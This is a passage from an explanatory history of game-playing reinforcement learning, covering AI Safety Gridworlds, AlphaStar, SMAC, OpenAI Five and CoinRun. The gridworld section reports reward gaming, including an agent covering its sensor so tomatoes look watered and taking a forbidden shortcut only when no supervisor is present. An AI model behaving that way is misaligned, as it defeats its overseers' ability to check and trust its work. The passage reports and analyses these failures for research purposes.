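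### A visible reward and a hidden score

In all these experiments, researchers compared the reward that the agent pursued with a score that it couldn't see. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned this comparison into a benchmark. Its environments are grids of at most ten by ten squares, on which the agent moves one square at a time. Each environment has a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R\*, which captures what the designers want and is hidden from the agent. Leike and colleagues call a problem a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same.

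They trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow. On four specification problems, both learned to earn high reward and performed badly:

| Environment | What R pays for | What R\* measures | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Entering arrow squares clockwise | Progress around the track | To step back and forth on one arrow |
| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered | To put a bucket over their heads, so that all tomatoes look watered |
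| Absent supervisor | Reaching the goal, with a penalty for a shortcut only if a supervisor is present | The same, with the penalty always applied | To take the shortcut when unsupervised |
| Side effects | Reaching the goal quickly | The same, minus a penalty for pushing a box where the agent can't move it back | To push the box into a corner |

The boat race is a small version of *CoastRunners*. Every second square of the track has an arrow worth 3 points, each step subtracts 1 point, and an episode lasts 100 steps. A boat that drives properly completes about twelve laps and earns 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points. Stepping on and off the same arrow earns the same score without completing a lap. This loophole scores no higher than racing, unlike the one in the lagoon, but the agents still ended up using it.

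In the side effects environment, the direct route earns 45 points of reward and the detour that keeps the box movable earns 43, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the gridworlds. The hidden penalty lowers the direct route's performance score to 35, so an agent that takes it earns two more points of reward than it would on the detour but scores eight points lower on performance.

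The robustness problems are closer to the altered Atari games. In one, the agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and in the test the bridge is one square away from where it was. Both agents failed badly, sometimes running straight into the lava. Leike and colleagues considered specification problems more urgent, because an agent earns more reward by becoming more robust but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

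Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the specification problems could be called unfair, because the agent has no way to tell whether the bucket is a cheat or a clever sprinkler system. They agree that the failures were to be expected, since neither algorithm has any means of dealing with such problems. But they argue that designers will make mistakes of this kind in real applications, and that an agent could do better if, for example, it generally preferred reversible actions or could ask people for feedback. This seems right, though it means that the poor results reveal little about A2C or Rainbow. The gridworlds are more useful for testing proposed remedies. Leike and colleagues caution that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none, and that tuning an agent to their particular performance functions would not count as progress. Researchers still use the split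 between R and R\*, most recently for language-model agents in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026).

### What the hidden score assumed

Shane Legg, who had defined intelligence as success at collecting reward across many environments and had helped build DQN, also co-wrote the two papers on learned rewards and the gridworlds paper. The new work kept much of the older outlook. The researchers assumed that a task can be written as a reward, that the researcher knows the true one, and that failure appears as a gap between the true score and the reward the agent pursues.

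These assumptions let researchers measure what had been a vague worry. Ibarz and colleagues could plot predicted reward against game score and see when an agent began to exploit errors in the predicted reward. Synthetic labels let them run many experiments without paying anyone to watch clips. The same assumptions made theorems possible. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of reward functions hackable if a change of policy can raise one and lower the other. It proves that when an agent may choose any policy, including partly random ones, any two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable unless one gives all policies the same value.

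The weak point in this research was the true score, the standard for judging whether an agent had succeeded. *CoastRunners* didn't have one, and Clark and Amodei could see that the boat had failed only because they knew what a race is. The Atari experiments used the game score as the standard, even when a person wanted something else. The human labeller for *Montezuma's Revenge* marked clips down when the character died. The game doesn't deduct points for dying, so Ibarz and colleagues recorded this as a misalignment between the human's reward and the "true" one. The resulting agent was passive and scored badly, partly because of these penalties and partly because of labelling mistakes. But it is sensible to want the character to stay alive, and the experiment counted that wish as an error even though it was meant to teach agents what people want.

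Leike and colleagues acknowledge that outside their gridworlds the performance function exists only implicitly, as the behaviour the designer wants, and that neither the agent nor the designer can consult it. They left out problems of reward learning and human oversight because these were harder to express as gridworlds. The framework also does not cover cases where two people want different things from the same agent, or where someone finds out what they want only after seeing a result. Later researchers came closer to such cases with Minecraft tasks that people judged directly. Even when the reward is correct, an agent can learn a different goal that happens to earn it, and no gap between reward and performance then appears during training, as later experiments with the game CoinRun showed.

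## 2017 to 2022: StarCraft II and matches against professionals

The alignment experiments on Atari depended on whether the game score was the right measure of success. StarCraft II largely avoids that problem because a player either wins or loses. It also has professional players, so researchers could compare an agent with experts instead of a tester who had practiced for two hours. Later arguments were about how the agent won and what its wins showed.

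### What StarCraft II added to Atari

In a standard match, two players start with small bases in different parts of a map. Their workers gather minerals and gas, which pay for buildings, research and an army. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies.

*StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Ewalds et al., 2017) explained why the game is harder than Atari games. A player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and must send scouts to learn what the opponent is building. A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour, and a bad early decision may do no harm until the armies meet. An Atari controller allows 18 actions, while a StarCraft player has about 10⁸ to choose from at each step, because there are hundreds of commands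 and many can apply to any point on the screen.

DeepMind and Blizzard Entertainment, the game's developer, produced the paper and together released a research interface. Researchers already had an unofficial interface for the original StarCraft that let programs give separate orders to every unit, but amateurs could still beat the best programs. The new interface made agents play roughly as people do, by moving a camera, drawing a box around units to select them and choosing a target on the screen. Agents could therefore learn more easily from recordings of human games, and they did not need inhuman speed. Blizzard had also balanced the game for players who must divide their attention between the economy and the army, and Vinyals and colleagues wanted to keep that balance.

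Their first agents reached the level of a novice on seven small practice tasks but made no significant progress on the full game. Winning or losing gives a reward only at the end of a match, so the interface also offered Blizzard's running score, which counts a player's resources, units and buildings. That score is only loosely related to winning, because a player can keep raising it by mining without ever attacking.

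### Imitation and the league

DeepMind's solution was AlphaStar. As Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, its training had three main parts:

1. A neural network learned to predict what people would do next, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It also received a summary of each player's strategy, such as the first 20 units and buildings. The resulting agent was already better than 84% of ranked players.
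2. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no discount for the length of the game. It received extra reward for following strategies sampled from human games, and a penalty for straying too far from the imitation policy.
3. Its opponents came from a league, a growing collection of agents and frozen copies of their earlier versions.

AlphaStar relied on human data because random exploration rarely finds a new strategy in StarCraft. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, since it hasn't learned to use them, so training pushes it back to ground units. In a smaller experiment with one race and one map, an agent trained without human data got a rating of 149. On the same scale, a player that does nothing scores 0 and the "very easy" built-in opponent scores 418. An agent trained only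 to imitate human players reached 936, and one that made full use of human data reached 1,540.

The league was a response to a weakness of self-play. Strategies in StarCraft can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that plays only against its latest version may switch from rock to paper, then to scissors and back to rock, improving against its current opponent each time without becoming any better overall. The standard remedy is to play against all past versions equally often, but this wastes many games on opponents that the agent always beats. AlphaStar's main agents instead met difficult opponents more often. If w_B is the share of games that the agent wins against opponent B, the chance of choosing B is

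P(B) = (1 − w_B)^p / Σ_C (1 − w_C)^p

where the sum runs over all the candidates C, and a higher p concentrates training on the hardest. With p at 1 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it would play them in about 7%, 33% and 60% of its games.

An agent can only learn to counter strategies that some opponent uses, so the league also included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. Some trained only against the main agents and others against the whole league. A risky trick that beat a main agent was useful even if the exploiter played poorly otherwise, because the main agent then had to learn a defence. The final league trained three main agents, one for each race, and nine exploiters for 44 days, and saved almost 900 versions of them.

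The smaller experiments support this design. Simple self-play and a method that also practised against past versions got similar overall ratings, 1,519 and 1,540. But simple self-play's win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixed method. Adding the two kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

### Ten wins and a loss

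In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar played two professionals in private. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and, a week later, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind announced the results the next month in a post, *AlphaStar* (2019), which ranked MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, although TLO normally played Zerg.

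The match conditions differed from those of 2017. The network received a list of units with their properties and saw every visible part of the map at once, without moving a camera. The professionals also faced a different agent in each game, so neither could study an opponent's habits over a series, as they could against a person.

DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa played it live on 24 January. He loaded powerful ground units called Immortals into a warp prism, a flying transport, and sent it to raid the agent's base. The agent turned its whole army back to defend. When the prism withdrew out of sight, the army set off again. MaNa repeated the raid, and the agent kept responding the same way. It sent Oracles after the prism, although Oracles can't shoot at flying units, and never built a Phoenix, which could have shot it down. MaNa used the time to build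 a stronger army and won.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, considers three explanations for the loss. The agent may have struggled with the camera. It had also trained for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa, and those agents won 94% of their games against agents with that little training. Or all the agents may have had flaws that a player could exploit, and MaNa needed a few games to find one. Korzekwa favours the first two explanations but finds the third hard to dismiss, since an agent learns to handle only the tactics that its training opponents use. DeepMind had estimated the camera version's rating at above 7,000, almost level with the other version's and higher than either professional's. One game isn't enough to show that this estimate was wrong, but the estimate was based on games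 against other agents, which may never have tried MaNa's raids.

### Speed and strategy

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not through faster clicking, faster reactions or its view of the map. Its evidence included AlphaStar's reaction time of about 350 milliseconds and its average number of actions per minute, the usual measure of a player's speed, which was lower than either professional's.

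Players objected that an average action rate is a poor measure of speed in a battle that lasts a few seconds. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, explained that the agent could take up to 50 actions in any five seconds, a rate of 600 a minute. It could take most of those in one second. DeepMind later clarified that AlphaStar's rate of effective actions in bursts was sometimes higher than both players', and that TLO's very high average came partly from rapid-fire keys.

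Korzekwa checked the recordings to see what the players were doing when they acted fastest. In the second game, MaNa was fastest early on, when he switched back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving any orders. AlphaStar was fastest in combat, where it moved individual units, picked out weak targets and used special abilities without a misplaced click. Korzekwa also examined 15 games between professionals for comparison.

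| Actions per minute | AlphaStar | Professionals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the matches | 277 | 390 (MaNa), 678 (TLO) | DeepMind |
| Average, second game against MaNa | 180 | 270 | Korzekwa |
| Fastest five seconds of that game | 495 | 615 | Korzekwa |
| Usual peak in combat | about 500 or more | 200 to 350 | Korzekwa |

He found no professional who clearly exceeded 450 in combat once he left out repeated clicks and orders to distant bases. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed had probably won it the matches. The analysis depends on his judgement of when a player was mainly fighting, and he is not an expert player. But MaNa similarly considered unit control the agent's greatest strength and said that mechanics had decided the games. In one game, the agent's Stalkers beat an army of Immortals, to which they normally lose, because the agent split them into three groups and controlled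 all three precisely at the same time.

Readers who discussed Korzekwa's analysis online disagreed about whether this mattered. A former semi-professional player argued that people's hands are fast enough for such bursts, as MaNa's idle switching showed, and that people are limited by how quickly they can work out the right action. On this view, AlphaStar was better at the skill that separates professionals from amateurs, and complaining about its speed was like complaining that a chess program calculates too quickly. Others replied that a person who knows where to click may still miss. They also argued that an agent with perfect unit control hardly needs the long-term planning with hidden information that DeepMind had chosen StarCraft to test.

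Speed of thought is part of StarCraft, so AlphaStar's wins were real, but they are much weaker evidence of planning. Korzekwa similarly concludes that either AI can plan far ahead and weigh competing priorities, or a task that seems to require these abilities can be done without them, at least at a high level. The ten wins alone don't show which is true.

### Whether a match can be fair

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) argue in *Leveling the Playing Field* that no contest between a person and a machine can be completely fair. They list seven ways the two sides may differ: what they perceive, how they can act, how much they have practised, what knowledge others have given them, how much computing power they have, whether emotions and fatigue affect them, and what they know about the world in general. AlphaStar's camera and action limits concern only the first two. The two sides also differed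 in practice, since each of the December agents had up to 200 years of it, and in general knowledge, since MaNa knew from ordinary life what a transport is for.

Canaan and colleagues argue that removing the differences between human and machine players one by one doesn't make a match fair. If the human may use every aid the machine has, the contest becomes one algorithm playing against itself. But no program could ever count as having mastered a game if it had to give up everything that looks like mere calculation. A completely fair match would require an opponent equivalent to a human being, including a person's history. They conclude that success at a single game isn't enough to infer human-level intelligence.

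This argument is a convincing answer to headlines about human-level AI, but it still allows narrower conclusions. Researchers can change one condition at a time and see how much the result depends on it. Canaan and colleagues themselves value these contests partly because researchers often remove some of the machine's advantages after a first success, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar later in 2019.

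### Grandmaster

The new version could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and moving the camera counted as one of them. It could play all three races. In the summer of 2019 it played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The highest league there is called Grandmaster. Vinyals and colleagues report these results for the final agents:

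| Race | Rating | Ranked players below it | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 |

Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* was more exact in its subheading, which said AlphaStar beat "all but the very best humans". To check their rating method, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to TLO's recent games and got a rating of 6,334, higher than that of any of the three agents. With a camera view and a stricter speed limit, AlphaStar was thus roughly as strong as a professional an earlier version had beaten 5–0, although he had played those games with an unfamiliar race.

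DeepMind's second post titled *AlphaStar*, published in October 2019, presented the agent as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without any restrictions on the game. TLO, who had helped set the limits on the agent and was a co-author of the *Nature* paper, said that its control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman". In recordings that players had shared, Korzekwa found peaks of about 380 actions a minute, which occurred outside combat.

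Further experiments by Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the later agents did not depend on the exact speed limit. Halving it lowered their rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. Removing it lowered the rating to 1,392, possibly because the agents then spent their training on unit control and learned fewer strategies. These agents played other agents rather than people, and they had no trouble with misplaced clicks at any speed, so the experiments do not show what decided the games against MaNa.

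In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Liu (2021) argues that the conditions still favoured the agent. He studied all 90 published games and built a small copy of the system. The agent's camera hid some details of enemy units outside the view, but the agent could still see and select its own units anywhere. In the Protoss games, human opponents made more actions per minute than AlphaStar (247 against 200) but fewer effective ones (154 against 182). Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could select distant units more flexibly than a person, but say it did not seem to exploit this in practice.

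Liu's description of the agent's mistakes is more revealing. In one game, its army attacked a position defended by Lurkers, units that are invisible until the other player brings a detector. The army advanced and retreated for minutes, but the agent never built a detector, although it could have. In another game, it kept ordering invisible melee fighters to attack a cannon they couldn't reach because the opponent's workers stood around it. A person who knew why the attack was failing would have killed the workers first. Liu attributes these failures to a lack of reasoning. He chose striking cases, and a few games can't establish the cause, but as in MaNa's raids, the agent repeated a response that wasn't working and didn't look for another.

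The Battle.net test could easily miss this kind of weakness because opponents played an anonymous account and had little chance to look for its flaws. Vinyals and colleagues say that the test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would cope with repeated attempts to exploit it. Blizzard had also changed its map selection shortly before the test, and the team used only the four maps in the new selection that AlphaStar had trained on. The Grandmaster rating measured how well AlphaStar did on familiar maps against strong players who mostly met it once. It measured far more than an Atari score, because people vary their play and would beat a fixed sequence of moves. But after seeing the final version, MaNa said, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

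DeepMind had suggested in January that league training could help make AI safer, because it favours the strategies least likely to go wrong. The exploiters made AlphaStar more robust against the other agents. That robustness extends to people only if the exploiters find the same weaknesses that people would, and the games that MaNa and Liu's players won show that they missed some.

### Winning battles blind

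Most laboratories could not afford anything like AlphaStar's training, and many used a smaller benchmark. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), or SMAC, leaves out the economy and consists of short battles against the game's built-in opponent. A separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is near it. The purpose was to study cooperation. For example, a team might have to concentrate its fire on one enemy at a time, or block a narrow corridor so that a larger force can't surround it.

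By 2022, several methods won almost every battle in most of the 14 scenarios. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the agents needed to see to win this often. The researchers trained policies that received only the number of the current time step and which unit they controlled. These policies were open-loop, like the Brute's lists of Atari moves, and could not see enemies, teammates or even their own health.

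In some scenarios, the blind teams won as often as teams that could see. In others, such as 27 marines against 30, they won less often but still did well. In all but four scenarios, at least one blind team learned a good policy. This was possible because every battle in a scenario began with the same units in nearly the same places, so a team could learn a sequence of orders that worked and repeat it. The sighted teams' high win rates were therefore not evidence that they cooperated, or that they responded to the enemy at all, although this does not prove that they had memorised their moves.

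The new benchmark, SMACv2, draws the units on each side at random, varies where they start, and gives each type of unit its true ranges of sight and attack. Blind policies failed in every scenario. Two leading methods, QMIX and MAPPO, won roughly half their battles when the sides were equal and very few when 20 units faced 23. Ellis and colleagues added a harder version in which an enemy may remain invisible to all but the first unit that spots it, so that unit has to reveal the enemy's position to its teammates through its behaviour. In both versions, the test battles are new but come from the same random process as the training battles. SMACv2 therefore tests whether a team can handle new arrangements of familiar units, but not new kinds of enemy or new goals.

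### StarCraft in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Liu still considered StarCraft II unsolved in the form DeepMind and Blizzard had proposed, in which an agent plays through the same screen and commands as a person. Recent research has mostly used the game to test language models instead. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes an interface that turns the state of a match into text, grouping similar units and listing them by distance, and has the model answer with written commands. It supports full-length games with all three races and lets models play against each other. An earlier text version, TextStarCraft II, also used full-length games but did not support all three races or matches between models.

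*Adaptive Command* (2025) has language models adjust a policy during the game, and *JEV-Star* (2026) combines language-model planning with fast, computationally light control of the units. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents take the researchers' role of developing programs that play games, including StarCraft II and *Civilization*. These projects return to the question of planning, which AlphaStar's fast control of its units had obscured. But with a text interface, software does part of the player's work by finding, identifying and sorting the units before the model chooses what to do.

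## 2017 to 2019: Dota 2 and training at large scale

While DeepMind worked on StarCraft II, OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, picked before the match from more than a hundred characters with different abilities. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes towards the enemy base. Heroes earn gold and experience, mostly by killing creeps and each other, and spend the gold on items. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Matches last about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings.

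OpenAI (2018) argued that games like Dota 2 capture more of the messiness of the real world than chess or Go. It also wanted a problem that existing methods could not solve, so that its researchers would have to invent better ones. They expected to need something like hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns long routines and chooses between them instead of choosing every small action.

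### The one-against-one bot

The first public version played a one-against-one form of the game. It learned by self-play, apart from an opening manoeuvre that OpenAI trained separately. In August 2017 it beat SumaiL, a top one-against-one player, 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. The next day it beat the former world champion Dendi 2–0 on stage at The International, the game's main tournament.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) recounts that the bot had already lost a game that week to a professional called Pajkatt. He bought a magic wand unusually early, lured the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added the purchase to the item lists it used in training.

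Visitors to the tournament then played over 1,000 games against the bot and found three kinds of winning tactic. In one, the player repeatedly lured the bot's creeps away as soon as they appeared. Dozens ended up chasing the player around the map, and the bot eventually lost its tower. Another tactic used two items that let the player outrun the bot and get an early kill. OpenAI thought it could fix these weaknesses in the same way as the wand, but recognised that a five-against-five agent would have to handle strange situations it had never seen.

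### How OpenAI Five learned

The five-against-five agent, OpenAI Five, consists of five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that software reads the state of the match from the game's programming interface and gives each copy about 16,000 numbers, 7.5 times a second, instead of the screen image. A human player could find nearly all of this information, but only by clicking through menus and around the map. Hand-written scripts buy the items, choose which abilities to improve, and steer the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

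A reward only for winning would arrive after about 20,000 decisions. OpenAI therefore shaped the reward, using team members' knowledge of the game to decide what else should count:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
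| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |

Every reward except the one for winning is multiplied by 0.6 every ten minutes of the match. Destroying a barracks is nominally worth 6, more than victory, but after half an hour it is worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3. The training process also subtracts the other team's average reward from each hero's, so that two teams in self-play can't both do well by collecting gold and leaving each other alone.

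A setting called team spirit, written τ, controls how far teammates share their rewards. If ρ_i is what hero i earned itself and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, the hero receives

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

Suppose one hero dies while holding off the enemy, and this lets a teammate collect 300 gold. Leaving aside the other adjustments, the first hero earns −1 and the second earns 1.8. If τ is 0, each hero keeps its own reward, so training discourages the first hero's sacrifice. If τ is 1, the five heroes split the total equally and each receives (1.8 − 1)/5 = 0.16, so training encourages the sacrifice. OpenAI started τ at 0.3, because heroes learned basic skills faster when their rewards depended mainly on their own actions, and later raised it to 1.

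Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller agent with rewards only for winning or losing. It learned much more slowly but still came to beat their hand-written bot consistently. They did not test whether an agent could reach professional level this way.

To prepare the agent for unfamiliar opponents, OpenAI randomised the heroes, their starting strength and the items they bought. It also randomised the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that guards a valuable reward. Early agents always lost to Roshan and learned to avoid it, so they would have had little reason to try again once they were strong enough to win. Because Roshan's health was sometimes close to zero, even a weak team could win and discover the reward.

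The game itself also kept changing, because its publisher released new versions. OpenAI avoided starting again each time through what it called surgery. Suppose part of the network computes y = Wx from its inputs x, and the researchers want to add new inputs x′, such as the time until a bonus appears. They give the new inputs weights of zero:

y = Wx + 0 · x′

The enlarged network at first behaves exactly as before, and training then adjusts the new weights if the information is useful. OpenAI performed over twenty such operations in ten months and moved the agent to a new version of the game eight days before its match against the world champions.

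OpenAI (2019) reported that the agent had by then played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself. Updating the network took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. Running the practice games also took tens of thousands of processor cores.

### From the 2018 defeats to the world champions

OpenAI Five's early wins came in a much simpler version of Dota 2. In June 2018 it beat amateur teams in matches where both sides had to use the same five heroes. Players could not become invisible, fight Roshan or place wards, which reveal hidden parts of the map. In July, OpenAI allowed wards and Roshan and raised the number of heroes to 18, PC Gamer reported in *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots remove 'significant' match restrictions*.

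On 5 August the agent won two games against a team of strong players, four of whom had been professionals. It lost the third after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. In these games each hero still had its own courier, which enemies could not kill, while in normal Dota each team shared one vulnerable courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the extra couriers had shaped the agent's style because they kept bringing healing items, which let its heroes go on attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI switched training to a single courier on 18 August. Four days later the agent began its matches at The International, where it lost to the professional team paiN Gaming and then to a team of Chinese stars. Both games were close for at least the first 20 minutes.

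After eight times as much training in total, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, on 13 April 2019. It won the two games in 38 and 21 minutes. Irpan (2019) noted that one ranking placed OG only about eleventh at the time, but thought this hardly mattered because earlier projects had moved from semi-professional to professional level with more training.

The remaining restrictions matter more. The match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out four items and bonuses that let a player control several units at once. Two teams can be formed from 17 heroes in 4,900,896 ways, few enough for OpenAI to calculate the agent's estimated chance of winning with every line-up and choose heroes by minimax, as old chess programs chose moves. All 117 heroes would give about 2 × 10¹⁶ line-ups, too many to check one by one. In the first game, the agent's estimated chance of winning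 rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. That estimate came from self-play and may not have been accurate against people. But choosing heroes is a large part of professional Dota, and OG had to do it from an unusually small pool.

OpenAI had tried training the agent with more heroes. After several weeks with up to 25, it played the new ones better than about 95% of players, which was still well below professional level. In a separate experiment, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, but the comparison covered only the early stages of training. The win over OG is good evidence that the agent could beat a top team in the restricted game, but not that it could have done so in the full game.

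### Ten wins in a row

Five days after the match, OpenAI opened the agent to the public for a long weekend, in an event called Arena. Unlike the opponents in AlphaStar's anonymous games, Arena players knew what they were facing, could try repeatedly and compared notes online. Berner and colleagues report 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 teams. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play began. Excluding those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

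One team won ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, its players avoided group fights and attacked along separate lanes. They killed the agent's creeps before the creeps could reach the team's base, which made its buildings much harder to damage. They also used invisibility to escape ambushes and attack buildings. The agent was slow to defend its Ancient.

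An agent can have such a weakness and still win 99% of its games, because the win rate is an average over whatever tactics people used. Suppose a tactic beats the agent nine times in ten, but players use it in only one game in 200, and the agent wins all the others. Its win rate is 1 − 0.9/200, or 99.55%. If every opponent used the tactic equally well, the win rate would be 10%. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* noted that OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning, so it could not adapt during the weekend either.

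Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. This seems fair, since GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that only 115 people beat the agent in competitive games, and on average they were very highly rated. But the ten wins show that a skilled team could beat it repeatedly. Brockman blamed some of the agent's weaknesses on its hand-written parts, which training would not improve, and thought the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility.

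The AI researcher and game designer Mike Cook had warned of something similar in a blog post on the earlier matches. According to Canaan and colleagues, he thought the agent might fail in situations that self-play had never produced, and that its skill in team fights could make it look better at the whole game than it was. The team that beat it ten times won largely by avoiding fights. Cook also doubted that the agent's reactions were comparable to a person's. OpenAI had increased its reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, but it still interrupted spells and combined abilities with a precision that seemed impossible for people. He still viewed the project positively overall.

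### Teamwork, sacrifice and planning

A professional commentator known as Blitz said playing OpenAI Five felt like facing "five selfless players". Another commentator, Sheever, played alongside the agent in 2019 and said her teammate "gave his life for me".

The five copies did coordinate, but this was easier for them than it would be for five people. They all used the same network and received almost the same information at every step, so they had little need to communicate. The games in which people replaced some of the copies are better evidence of teamwork. The agent had trained only with copies of itself, and OpenAI was surprised at how well it played with human teammates without further training. However, OpenAI's account of this zero-shot test relies on testers' impressions and gives no measure of how much the agent helped.

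"Sacrifice" fits the behaviour, because a hero may give up its own gold or life to benefit the team, but it is misleading about the motive. With team spirit at 1, all five heroes receive the same reward, so training gives a hero no separate interest to give up.

The evidence for long-term planning is harder to judge. OpenAI based the claim partly on the agent's habit of passing up immediate gold to gain control of the map. Berner and colleagues also continued training a skilled agent with discount factors that gave more weight to distant rewards, and it won more often as they extended the horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes. This shows that training could use rewards that came minutes later. But as with DQN's tunnel in *Breakout*, this doesn't require the network to represent a plan.

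In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans in the network's hidden state, a memory that each copy of the network updates at every step. They trained small additional networks called decoders to predict future events from the hidden state, such as whether a hero would soon help to destroy a particular tower. The decoder's target is 1 just before the event and is multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each step further back, so a minute before the event it is about 0.61.

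The decoders often predicted attacks 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and their predictions generally improved as the agent trained. In the first game against OG, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, they predicted an attack on another tower, then stopped predicting it when an enemy hero arrived to defend. Raiman and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent planned its objectives in advance.

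The hidden state clearly contained information about what would happen next, but that information was not necessarily a plan. The decoders also learned to predict when the enemy would destroy the agent's own buildings, which the agent certainly did not plan. A spectator who sees five heroes walking towards a tower can predict an attack too. To test whether the hidden state held a plan or only a forecast, researchers could give a decoder only the current observations and see whether it predicts as well. They could also alter the hidden state and check whether the heroes head for a different tower. Raiman and colleagues did neither. After Arena, OpenAI still wanted to find out how much the agent relied on broad strategic decisions and how much on snap judgements.

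### What OpenAI concluded about scale

For OpenAI, the main result was that it had not needed the new algorithms it expected to invent. The agent learned with PPO, an existing method that other researchers were using on Atari, once OpenAI scaled up the training. François Chollet, a Google researcher quoted in a later VentureBeat article on games in AI, was unimpressed by such milestones because he thought researchers already knew that a large enough network could master a game with enough varied practice. But OpenAI's own researchers had believed that games this long would need a fundamental advance, so the result answered an open question.

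Computing power was only part of the explanation. After the match against OG, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game, using the settings they had developed over the previous ten months. The new agent used about a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI Five and beat it in over 98% of games. OpenAI Five had spent much of its training on older versions of the game and on settings that OpenAI later abandoned, and repeated surgery may have held it back.

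The method also depends on a simulator that can supply thousands of years of practice. OpenAI argued that this was less limiting than it sounds, because it had used the same training system to teach a robot hand to turn a block entirely in simulation, and the skill then worked on a physical robot. Berner and colleagues hypothesized that these methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams that researchers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies.

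## 2018 to 2022: CoinRun and agents that learn the wrong goal

OpenAI Five played new opponents but always on the same map. Another team at OpenAI wanted to measure how much of an agent's skill carries over to levels it has never seen. Most video games have too few levels for this, so the team wrote a game that generates new levels.

### Levels from a generator

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun. The player starts at the far left of a level and must jump over obstacles and dodge enemies to reach a coin at the far right. A collision ends the level, and the coin is the only reward. A number called a seed determines each level's layout. There are about four billion seeds, so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others.

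Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, of which each agent saw about two million. They then tested the agents with no further training. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for two networks, the one from the 2015 DQN study and a deeper one from IMPALA.

| Training levels | DQN network, training levels | DQN network, new levels | IMPALA network, training levels | IMPALA network, new levels |
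|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

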